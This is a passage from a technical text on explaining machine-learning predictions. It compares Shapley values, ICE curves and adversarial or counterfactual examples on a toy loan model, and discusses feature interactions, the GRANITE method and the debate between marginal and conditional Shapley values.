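where F is the filter and y′ the desired label. Without F, this is an ordinary targeted attack. The amount of noise matters, because too much would replace the face with a different one. For one set of faces, Jeanneret and colleagues ran the noising process for only 5 of its 50 steps.

The method flipped over 99% of decisions about smiling and age on this set, and over 99% of decisions about whether a car in a traffic scene should drive on or slow down. To flip a "smile" decision, it changed an average of 2.8 or 2.9 facial attributes, depending on the distance measure, while the team's earlier method changed 3.7. It did less well on ImageNet, whose photographs are more varied. There, it switched decisions between zebra and sorrel horse in 47% of cases with one distance measure and 81% with another. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier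 also relies on the background, and that choosing a target class without considering the scene makes little sense.

They then used the explanations to predict how the classifier would label new photographs. Many of the "old" versions of young faces were frowning, so they photographed a person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the classifier's answer from young to old. The altered "smile" images suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier did label a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up increased its confidence.

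These demonstrations used individual photographs, so they don't show how often the classifier makes such mistakes. But the cheekbone photograph is a particularly clear case of an adversarial example that is also an explanation. It is adversarial by Freiesleben's test because the label is wrong, and it also helps a person understand something about the classifier.

The filter restricts what the method can find. Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers use patterns people can't see, and the filter removes many of these before the classifier receives the image. The frown shows a viewer one thing that affects the decision, but a much smaller, invisible change might also have flipped it.

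Related methods also need information from outside the model being explained to decide which changes are meaningful. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a second, robust classifier to keep the search away from changes that mean nothing to a person. This allows the method to explain any ImageNet classifier, but the resulting picture partly reflects the robust model. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds causal guidance to the attack, and *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends diffusion-based counterfactuals to models that predict a number instead of a class.

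The idea also works outside images. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Many earlier explanation methods for these models only deleted links. *ATEX-CF* also adds links, and uses attack methods to find the ones most likely to change the model's decision.

### What a raw attack tells a developer

An adversarial example without any of these constraints is of little use to the person affected by a decision. A developer, who can change the model, can learn more from it. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 for every item it sends to the wrong address. A counterfactual that turns a 6 into a 5 by removing the line at the lower left suggests that the classifier uses the right part of the digit. If a few stray dots around a 0 make the classifier label it as a 5, that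 adversarial image reveals a weakness that someone could exploit for money.

The loan applicant's invented pets are just as informative. An honest applicant can't act on them, but a developer who sees that two more pets lead to approval knows that the model relies on a feature it shouldn't use, and can remove that feature. Browne and Swift make a similar point about a hiring model whose counterfactuals change only race or gender. These counterfactuals explain the decision well, even though they give everyone a reason to reject it.

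The chapter *Adversarial Examples* recommends that developers attack their own models before someone else does. When an attack succeeds, the developer still has to find the cause of the weakness. Trying the altered input on retrained copies of the model, as Crawford and colleagues did, helps to distinguish a pattern in the data from a quirk of one training run, because retraining on the same data is unlikely to remove the pattern but may remove the quirk.

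## Three answers to one prediction, and the part that interactions play

The approved loan applicant has an income of 0.5, a loan length of 0.2 and a −1 contract, and the model 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 gives a score of 0.4. For this one prediction, the three methods give the following answers:

| | Income | Length | Contract type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Slope of the ICE curve | 2 | −3 | no slope; a switch raises the score to 1.6 |
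| Smallest adversarial change (Euclidean) | −0.062 | +0.092 | stays fixed |

Income ranks first by Shapley value, by a wide margin, but the ICE curve is steeper for length than for income, and the adversarial example changes length more. Contract type ties with length on Shapley value. Its negative sign is accurate in that the other contract would give a higher score, but this also means that switching the contract alone can never turn this approval into a refusal.

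The answers differ because each method compares the applicant with something different. Shapley values use the average applicant, and length has a small Shapley value because the applicant's 0.2 is close to the average of 0. The ICE curve compares the applicant with copies that differ only in length, and its slope doesn't depend on how unusual the actual length is. The adversarial search looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. That boundary is straight when the contract type is fixed, so the two changes have the same 3-to-2 ratio as the slopes. ICE and the adversarial example therefore had to agree on the ranking here, but they can disagree when the boundary curves.

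Interactions also contribute to the disagreement. To see how much, we need to express Shapley values and ICE curves in the same terms.

### A Shapley value as an average over ICE curves

With the marginal value function, the model runs on hybrids that combine some of the applicant's values with some of another person's. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write the Shapley value as an average of differences between two such hybrids. In slightly simplified notation, this is

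φj = average over r of Σ w(S) · [ f(xj, h) − f(rj, h) ]

Here r is a reference case, w(S) is the weight from the Shapley formula, and h contains the values of all features except j. Those values come from the applicant for features in S and from r for the rest.

The two inputs in the brackets share the same h and differ only in feature j. They are therefore two points on a single ICE curve, the one that belongs to the hybrid:

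f(xj, h) − f(rj, h) = ICEh(xj) − ICEh(rj)

A Shapley value is thus an average height difference along ICE curves, measured from the reference case's value of the feature to the applicant's.

Suppose the feature is length and the reference applicant has a length of −0.5 and a +1 contract. In half of the orders, contract type comes before length, so the hybrid has the applicant's −1 contract, and its length curve falls by 2.1 between −0.5 and 0.2. In the other half, the hybrid keeps the +1 contract and its curve rises by 2.1. The average change is 0, as it is for every reference applicant on a +1 contract. If the reference applicant has a −1 contract, every hybrid does too, and the change is −3 × (0.2 − r2) for a reference length r2, which averages −0.6 over all lengths. Half of the population is on each contract, so the Shapley value of length is the average of 0 and −0.6, which is −0.3.

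The applicant's own ICE curve enters this average only when S contains all the other features, and that case has a weight of 1/d in a model with d features. Another 1/d goes to the reference cases' own curves, whose average is the partial dependence. Each of these shares is a third in a model with three features but only 1% in a model with 100, where the other 98% goes to hybrids. If the feature is additive, the weights make no difference because all the curves have the same shape. If it interacts with others, its Shapley value depends mostly on the model's output for inputs other than the one being explained.

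Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, regard this as a basic flaw. Their example is a model with a switch:

f = a1·x1 + a2·x2 if x6 is negative, and a3·x3 + a4·x4 if x6 is positive

For a case with a negative x6, the model uses only x1 and x2. The case's ICE curve for x3 is therefore flat, but x3 generally has a nonzero Shapley value, because some hybrids take a positive x6 from the reference case. If the features are independent and x6 is positive half the time, that value is a quarter of a3·(x3 − average of x3).

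Amoukou and Brunel are right that such a value doesn't describe the part of the model that produced the prediction. But, as in the reply to Gajewski and colleagues, the value compares the case with a population, and the predictions for half of that population depend on x3.

### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort explanation methods by how much of a feature's interactions they include. They define three effects of a feature j in terms of the value function v:

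- The pure effect is v({j}) − v(∅), the change when j is the only known feature.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value.
- The full effect is v(all features) − v(all except j), the change when j is revealed last.

The pure effect equals the partial dependence at the applicant's value minus the average prediction. The full effect is the height of the applicant's ICE curve at the actual value minus the curve's mean height over the population's values. The ICE curve for length is 1 − 3·x2, with a height of 0.4 at the applicant's length and a mean of 1, so the full effect is −0.6.

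| | Income | Length | Contract type | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Full effect | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Income has no interactions, so its pure effect, full effect and Shapley value are equal. The interaction between length and contract type contributes −0.6 to this applicant's prediction. Pure effects leave it out, and full effects count it twice, once for each feature. Shapley values split it equally between the two features, so only they add up to 0.4, the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

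Any model's prediction can be split in the same way into an average, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair of features, a term for each group of three, and so on. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) prove in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that a feature's marginal Shapley value is the sum of its main effect, half of each pair term that involves it, a third of each three-way term that involves it, and so on. The pure effect is the main effect alone, while the full effect includes all of these terms without dividing them.

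Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent and average 0. If all three features equal 1, each term equals 1. The pure effect of x1 is 1, its Shapley value is about 1.83 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), and its full effect is 3.

The effects can also have different signs. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. The pure effect of x1 is therefore 0.4, the Shapley value is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the full effect is −0.4. The case's ICE curve for x1 slopes downwards, although the partial dependence slopes upwards. As Liu and Hiabu point out, a Shapley value of 0 doesn't mean that a feature is inactive.

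Fumagalli and colleagues found that a word's effect changed sign in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value and full effect were positive, because "but" had a strong positive interaction with "bad" and another with "enjoyable". This makes sense, since "but" signals that the complaint before it isn't the final verdict. Whether "but" made the review more positive therefore depends on whether the rest of the sentence is present.

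Pure and full effects take much less computation than Shapley values. Each effect needs only two values of v, so computing all of them for a model with 30 features takes 62 values, compared with about a billion for exact Shapley values. If a feature's pure and full effects differ, the feature must be part of an interaction that matters for this case. If they are equal, the feature may still be part of interactions that cancel out.

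The framework doesn't include counterfactual explanations, and adversarial examples don't fit into it either, because they are altered inputs and not scores for features. But interactions affect them too. The slope of the model in one feature is the sum of the slopes of that feature's main effect and all its interactions, so an attack that follows the gradient depends on them all. In the loan model, length has no main effect, so the adversarial example changes length only because length interacts with contract type.

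### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home. The model is f = max(x1, x2), where x1 is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and 0 if not, x2 is the same for owning a home, and an output of 1 means approval. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, half own a home, and the two are independent. The prediction to be explained is for an applicant who has both.

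Both of this applicant's ICE curves are flat because either the home or the guarantor alone is enough for approval. Someone who looked only at these curves might conclude that neither feature matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the example "1 OR 1" to raise the same problem with methods that mask one feature at a time.

Both features have a Shapley value of 1/8. Three-quarters of all applicants get a loan, so the average prediction is 3/4. Whichever feature is revealed first raises the prediction to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore adds 1/4 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/8. The applicant's own ICE curve contributes nothing, but the curve for the guarantor feature rises from 0 to 1 for a hybrid without a home.

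An adversarial search has to change both features to get a refusal. It finds nothing if it may change only one.

Now suppose the bank requires both a guarantor and a home, and the applicant again has both:

| Rule | Pure effect of each | Shapley value of each | Full effect of each | Change needed for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor or home | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | lose both |
| Guarantor and home | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | lose either one |

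The pure effects are identical, so partial dependence can't distinguish a rule that needs only one of its two conditions from a rule that needs both. The interaction is −1/4 under the first rule, where the features are redundant, and +1/4 under the second, where they work only together. Shapley values differ between the rules, but a value of 1/8 alone could equally belong to a feature with a small, independent effect. The flat ICE curves and the two-feature adversarial example together show the redundancy. Neither is enough alone. For example, a feature the model ignores also has a flat curve.

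### Splitting the population until the answers agree

If interactions cause explanations to differ, one remedy is to divide the population into groups where the interactions are weak. One split is enough for the loan model. Among applicants with a −1 contract, the score is 2·x1 − 3·x2, which has no interactions. The pure effect, Shapley value and full effect of the applicant's length are then all −0.6.

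Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method in *GRANITE*. They start from a theorem about two explanations that fill in unknown features in the same way but treat interactions differently, as pure, partial and full effects do. For any feature, the two explanations differ only in interaction terms that involve that feature. (Another theorem attributes differences between the marginal and conditional versions to dependence between features.) The proof of the first theorem is short, because the main effect has the same weight in all three effects and cancels when one is subtracted from another. The theorem is useful because it gives an algorithm a precise quantity to minimise.

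GRANITE finds the groups as follows:

1. Take a sample of cases and run the model on every pair of them, with one feature's value from one case and the remaining values from the other. Do this for each feature.
2. Try splitting the sample in two at up to about 40 points along each feature.
3. For each possible split, calculate the pure and full effects within the two groups, using only a group's own members as reference data. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement.
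4. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they reach a set depth or become too small, and undo splits that achieve too little.

The method compares pure and full effects because they take little compute to calculate. Herbinger and colleagues note that bringing the two closer together also brings them closer to Shapley values. If all interactions are between pairs, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the pure and full effects, as it is for the loan applicant's length. With higher-order interactions, it can fall outside the range between them for a single case. But when features are independent, its average squared distance from the pure effect is at most a quarter of that between the pure and full effects.

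Some earlier methods cluster cases with similar ICE curves, which often produces groups that are hard to describe. A group defined by a few splits has a simple description, such as "working days after the early morning".

The agreement sought in GRANITE wouldn't remove every difference in the opening table. Within the −1 contract group, income still has the larger Shapley value, 1.0 against −0.6, while length still has the steeper slope and the larger adversarial change. The rankings differ because the applicant's income is further from the average than the length is, and splitting on contract type doesn't change that. Interactions explain why length has a Shapley value of −0.3 instead of −0.6, but not why income ranks first.

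#### Results on bike rentals and a robot arm

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike-sharing rentals from 2011 and 2012, using ten features of the date, time and weather. For the whole dataset, the ICE curves for hour, temperature, year and working day were far from their averages. GRANITE divided the data into three groups by working day and hour. In these groups, predicted rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. All the curves were flat in the early morning of working days, which could not be seen in the charts for the whole dataset.

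They also measured how much of the original disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence remained after one, two and three levels of splits, which produce at most two, four and eight groups:

| Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |

GRANITE chose the splits on training data and the percentages come from separate test data, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the groups to one sample. The similar results for three types of model suggest that the main interactions come from the rental data, not from one learning algorithm. But the percentages measure disagreement, which the splits minimise, so they don't show whether people understand the model better.

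A simulated robot arm was harder to simplify. A neural network predicted the distance between the tip of the arm and a target from eight joint angles, and the effect of one angle depended on several others. GRANITE produced eight groups, and therefore 64 separate curves for the eight features, a number Herbinger and colleagues describe as overwhelming. They then included the pair terms in the explanation, so the splits had to remove only interactions among three or more angles. Four groups were enough for a clear reduction, although some disagreement about individual pairs remained. The interaction between two of the angles had opposite signs in two of the groups, and a single chart of that pair would have averaged them together.

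#### The price of agreement

Splitting works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between the two contract types. If contract type were a continuous feature between −1 and 1, splitting it into eight equal groups would shrink the typical size of the interaction to an eighth of the original, but no finite number of groups would remove it completely. More groups also mean fewer cases in each and more charts to read.

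A feature that defines the groups can lose its importance within them. In one analysis of the bike data, working day had no importance within any group, because all the cases in a group had the same value. Herbinger and colleagues stress that it still matters for the model as a whole. Contract type likewise had a Shapley value of 0 in the comparison with other −1 contracts. An applicant who sees this 0 without the rule that defines the group would be misled, since switching contracts would raise the score.

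The first step also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 cases and ten features, it needs 10 million predictions, and its running time and memory use grow with the square of the number of cases. Herbinger and colleagues therefore used samples of 1,000 to 2,000 cases to find the groups. In their tests on simple simulated models, computing the predictions for 1,000 cases with 30 features took under ten seconds, so the calculation is mainly a problem when memory is short or the model is slow.

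Amoukou and Brunel also propose explanations by region, but their method, R-LOCO, measures each feature's effect on accuracy. It compares a model trained on all the features with one trained without the feature in question, and records how much worse the second predicts each actual outcome. R-LOCO then groups cases with similar losses in accuracy across all features and gives every member the group's average losses as its explanation. These averages can show which features matter for accurate predictions in that group, but not whether a feature raised or lowered one applicant's score. The method also requires known outcomes.

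An analyst can also leave the population whole and report the interaction as a separate item. The loan applicant's explanation would then be "income +1.0, length combined with contract type −0.6", which adds up to 0.4 and doesn't require an arbitrary split of the −0.6. A model with many features could have an enormous number of such items, but some models have far fewer. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of two decision trees, one using two features and the other using three different ones. Features in separate trees can't interact, so the full decomposition needs 10 averages instead of 31. Their software calculates the decomposition exactly for models made of shallow trees.

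## Correlated features and inputs that never occur

Explanations can disagree even about a model with no interactions, if its features are correlated. The loan model can't show this because its features are independent, so take a simpler model with two features:

f = x1

Suppose x1 is a person's income and x2 is their rent. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model uses only income. The person whose prediction is being explained has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and their score is 1. The decision changes at a score of 0.

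All three methods may run a model on inputs that the population rarely or never contains. The marginal value function keeps one person's known values and fills in the unknown ones from someone else. When x1 = 1 is known, about 16% of the reference cases contribute an x2 below −1, but only about 1 in 700 people with x1 = 1 has an x2 that low. An ICE curve for income (x1) extends below −2 while x2 stays at 1. People with x2 = 1 have an average x1 of 0.8, and −2 is more than four standard deviations below that. The adversarial search lowers x1 to 0 and leaves x2 at 1. About 9% of people with x2 = 1 have an income that low, so this input happens to be realistic, but the search has no constraint that keeps inputs near real data.

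The two value functions differ in only one row:

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Learning that someone's rent is 1 raises their expected income to 0.8, and conditional Shapley values include this effect. Rent then adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Income adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.6. The marginal Shapley values are 1 for income and 0 for rent. The ICE curve for rent is flat, and the smallest adversarial change leaves rent as it is, so only the conditional Shapley values attribute any of the prediction to rent.

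### What a random forest predicts without data

The unrealistic inputs cause no problem in this example, because the formula is simple and known. A trained model's predictions for such inputs depend on how it extrapolates.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with the simulation in which two variables are never both positive. The outcome was

Y = 10·X1² + [X2 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket again stands for 1 or 0. Each of the 1,000 cases fell with equal chance into one of three quadrants, and the fourth stayed empty. After training a random forest, they drew the ICE curves for X1 and put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value. For cases with a positive X2, all the dots are to the left of 0. The curves continue to the right anyway and rise roughly in proportion to X1², as they do for cases with a negative X2. No observation could have confirmed or contradicted this.

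A marginal Shapley value for a case with a positive X2 would average in predictions from the same empty quadrant, and the reader couldn't tell from the value that they were extrapolations. On an ICE plot with dots, the reader can see the gap. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar gap in real data on diabetes among 332 Pima Indians. The forest predicted a higher risk for some younger people if their skin folds were thicker, but the dots showed that this part of the curves was an extrapolation.

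Global measures have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across cases and measures how much the predictions get worse. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, found that permutation importance is biased when features are highly correlated, because models extrapolate poorly to the unusual combinations that shuffling creates.

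### The case for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the main argument for the marginal version. Income and rent may influence each other or share a cause in the real world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find one number's effect, an analyst should therefore set it to a chosen value without adjusting the others. This breaks its link with the other inputs, so they should keep their usual joint distribution. The result is the marginal value function, which requires no theory of how income and rent are related in the world.

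Their example uses the same model, f = x1, with two features that are always both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and the conditional version gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never reads x2. This doesn't contradict the null player property, because that property concerns the value function, and knowing x2 does change the expected prediction.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten available features. The conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They worry that in a fairness audit such credit could convince an auditor that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. The auditor couldn't tell from the Shapley values alone, because values of 0.6 and 0.4 would also result from the model 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 with independent features, which does use x2.

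The conditional values also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Suppose the bank's records contain a product code that always matches the contract type and that the loan model ignores. Without the code, length of loan and contract type each have a share of −0.3. Adding it changes the conditional shares to −0.4 for length and −0.1 each for contract type and product code. The marginal shares stay at −0.3 for length and contract type, and the product code gets 0. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives this effect for any feature with an exact copy, and points out that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different values if only one includes the copy.

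### The case for conditional values

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that very different formulas can give the same predictions for every real case. Suppose income (x1) and rent (x2) were always equal. Then x1 − x2 would be 0 for everyone, and adding any multiple of it to the model would change no one's score. The table lists explanations of four such models' predictions for the person with x1 = x2 = 1, with the value for income first and rent second.

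| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values | Smallest change to a score of 0 (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 0 |
| x2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, −1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.4, +0.2 |

The slopes of the ICE curves equal the marginal Shapley values because this person is exactly 1 above average on both features. A bank would make the same decisions with any of these models. Only the conditional Shapley values are the same for all four models, because they never use a prediction for an input outside the data.

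The last column also shows that a model can be right about every real case and still have adversarial examples nearby. For real people, the decision changes only when both features go from 1 to 0. In the fourth model, it switches at (0.6, 1.2), a much closer point that matches no real person. With 11·x1 − 10·x2, the smallest change that switches the decision is only 0.067. The data give no reason to prefer one of these models over another.

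#### Proxies for protected characteristics

The argument matters most when a model has no direct access to a protected characteristic but uses a feature correlated with it. In redlining, lenders refuse applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood stands in for race. Suppose the model is f = x1, where x1 describes the neighbourhood and x2 is the protected characteristic. The marginal version gives x2 exactly 0, even though the scores differ systematically between groups, while the conditional version gives it 0.4.

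Frye and colleagues tested this on US census data with two neural networks that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal value for sex was zero in the second network but not in the first, while the conditional values were similar for both. A woman who changed the entry for sex on her form might see no effect with the second network, as its marginal value suggests, but women as a group would get nearly the same results from either network. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) both warn that a provider can manipulate explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs without changing the decisions about real cases.

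#### Outliers that the calculation creates

In another experiment, the correct explanation was known. Each case consisted of 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five readings came from the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. An outlier detector identified every outlier, so a good explanation should give those five readings the five largest Shapley values. Frye and colleagues found that a quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

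The marginal calculation goes wrong because it mixes readings from "0" cases with readings from "1" cases, and the detector correctly treats the mixtures as outliers. The values may still describe how the detector responds to its inputs, but the user wants to know what is unusual about this case. Five of its readings don't match the other fifteen, and the marginal calculation is poorly suited to finding that out because it breaks the match between readings in most of its comparisons.

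If the model is accurate, conditional values also approximate how informative each feature is about the real outcome. Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

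### Does the purpose settle it?

Some of the experimental evidence in this dispute is circular. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, simulated a linear model with three normally distributed features. The usual marginal version of KernelSHAP was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy by the distance from the exact conditional values, so a method that estimates marginal values was bound to do badly. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models and found the marginal version far more accurate. They measured accuracy against each coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

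In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. A loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, while a biologist may care less about the model than about which genes affect a disease. They tested one case of each kind.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking. They explain that this follows from the model being linear, since replacing the feature with the largest marginal value by its average then changes the output most. The test therefore confirms only that marginal values predict the model's response.

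For the second case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then predicted the response with a lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. Giving credit to features the model doesn't use helps here because a gene that the lasso ignored may well be one of the true causes.

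Chen and colleagues also explained a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a false positive, but Chen and colleagues see it as a way to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature.

Choosing between the two versions by purpose resolves much of the dispute, because they measure different things. In the opening example, the score doesn't respond to the rent entered, but knowing someone's rent helps to predict their score. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the first kind of fact to tell whether the model uses a protected characteristic directly, and the second to detect a possible proxy. Extrapolation remains a problem, though. Marginal values are faithful to the whole model,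 including its behaviour on inputs it will never receive, so they can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

People may also find the less realistic version easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every unknown feature separately. This breaks the correlations among the unknown features too, so it produces even more inputs that could never occur.

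### The gap as an explanation in its own right

Herbinger and colleagues, who developed GRANITE, prove that the difference between the conditional and marginal explanations of a case is itself a local explanation, of the function

δ(S) = E[ (w − 1) · f(xS, X−S) ]

The average is over values of the unknown features drawn from their marginal distribution. The weight w is the density of the drawn values among cases that share the known features, divided by their density in the whole population. Values that are twice as common among those cases as in the population have a weight of 2, and values that cannot occur with the known features have a weight of 0. So δ(S) is how much the expected prediction changes when realistic combinations count for more and unrealistic ones for less.

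In the income and rent example, δ is 0 for every set except the one that contains only rent, where it is 0.8. Applying the Shapley formula to δ gives −0.4 for income and +0.4 for rent. Adding these to the marginal values of 1 and 0 gives the conditional values of 0.6 and 0.4. The theorem requires the weight to exist, so it doesn't cover features that are exact copies of each other.

If all the weights are 1, as they are for independent features, the gap disappears. GRANITE can therefore also search for groups in which the features are less dependent. Herbinger and colleagues give the example of the model 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, where X3 is −1 or +1 with equal chance and X4 varies around X3 with a standard deviation of 1. For a case with X4 = 1, the pure effect of X4 is 2 in the marginal version and about 2.76 in the conditional one, because X3 is more likely to be +1 when X4 is high. Within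 the group where X3 is +1, X4 gives no further information about X3, so the two versions are equal. Income and rent are harder to separate, because splitting a continuous feature into ranges weakens its correlation with another but doesn't remove it.

### Staying near the data

Marking the actual values on ICE curves takes almost no extra work. But the dots for one feature reveal an empty region only if the plot also separates the cases by the right second feature, as the simulation plot did by using different colours for positive and negative X2. If a region is empty because of a combination of five features, a reader will probably miss it.

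Accumulated local effects, a method by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, replace the partial dependence curve with one that needs only small changes to the feature. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals and takes the cases whose actual values lie in each one. The method calculates how much their predictions change between the interval's lower and upper ends, averages the changes, and adds up the averages from left to right. To measure the effect of work experience at around 30 years, it uses people with about that much experience, so it never assigns 30 years of experience to a 20-year-old. The curve is an average, so it can hide interactions as partial dependence does, and it doesn't explain a single case. Widening the intervals puts more cases in each one but brings back unrealistic inputs.

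For Shapley values, the obvious remedy is to draw the unknown features from realistic cases. Aas and colleagues propose four ways of doing this:

- Assume that the features are jointly normal and calculate the distribution of the unknown ones from the averages and correlations.
- Convert each feature to a normal scale, apply the same formula, and convert the results back.
- Use the training cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the case on the known features.
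- Use weighted training cases when few features are known and one of the normal formulas otherwise. In their experiments with ten features, the switch came after three.

Frye and colleagues instead train a generative model to fill in the missing features, or a second model that predicts v(S) directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models designed for tables of data. All these approaches add a source of error. If the conditional distribution is inaccurate, the explanation may partly reflect that inaccuracy, and someone has to check the second model as well as the first. The calculation can also be slow. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop for the 1,000 genes. They got similar results in seconds by training an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features, and explaining it with marginal values.

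*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third value function, in which the unknown features change with the known ones only where the known ones influence them causally. If income determines rent, setting rent to 1 does not change what we know about income, and the values are 1 and 0. If rent determined income, they would be 0.6 and 0.4. The distinction is sensible, but the analyst has to know which feature influences the other.

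*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that keeps the marginal draws but multiplies each prediction by the density of the input, so that impossible inputs hardly count. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between two predictions, each multiplied by the density of its input, instead of the difference between the predictions themselves. This would be hard to explain to a loan applicant.

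Another option is the Hoeffding decomposition, which splits a prediction into main effects and interactions while accounting for the correlations. In the opening example, it assigns the whole prediction to income. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, note that the decomposition is hard to estimate when features are dependent, although a recent algorithm makes this practical for decision trees. The theorem they rely on also assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges has some chance of occurring.

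Adversarial searches can stay near the data with the same tools that make counterfactual explanations plausible, such as a generative model. A simpler way is to use a distance that counts a change as small when it follows the correlations in the data (the Mahalanobis distance). The smallest change for the person in the opening example then lowers rent by 0.8 along with income, although the model ignores rent. All three methods thus face the same choice:

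| | Other features stay fixed | Other features follow the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for income and rent | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Slope of the curve for rent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Smallest change in income and rent | −1, 0 | −1, −0.8 |

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) treats feature scores as valid only if the calculation uses no input outside the data's distribution. That standard would be too strict for adversarial examples, because an attacker can submit an input that has never occurred before. A developer who searches only among realistic inputs won't find the weakness before the attacker does.

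## Features with a Shapley value of zero that decide the outcome

Loan length and contract type have equal Shapley values for the approved loan applicant, but of the two, only changing the length can turn the approval into a refusal. Researchers who analyse models with formal logic have found larger mismatches, in which a single feature decides the outcome but has a Shapley value of 0.

### What guarantees a decision and what can change it

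A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and that contains no feature the guarantee could do without. To find the loan applicant's, we fix some of the three values (income 0.5, length 0.2, contract type −1) in 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 and work out the lowest score the other features allow:

| Fixed features | Lowest possible score | Approval guaranteed? |
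|---|---|---|
| income | −2 | no |
| length | −2.6 | no |
| contract type | −5 | no |
| income and length | 0.4 | yes |
| income and contract type | −2 | no |
| length and contract type | −2.6 | no |

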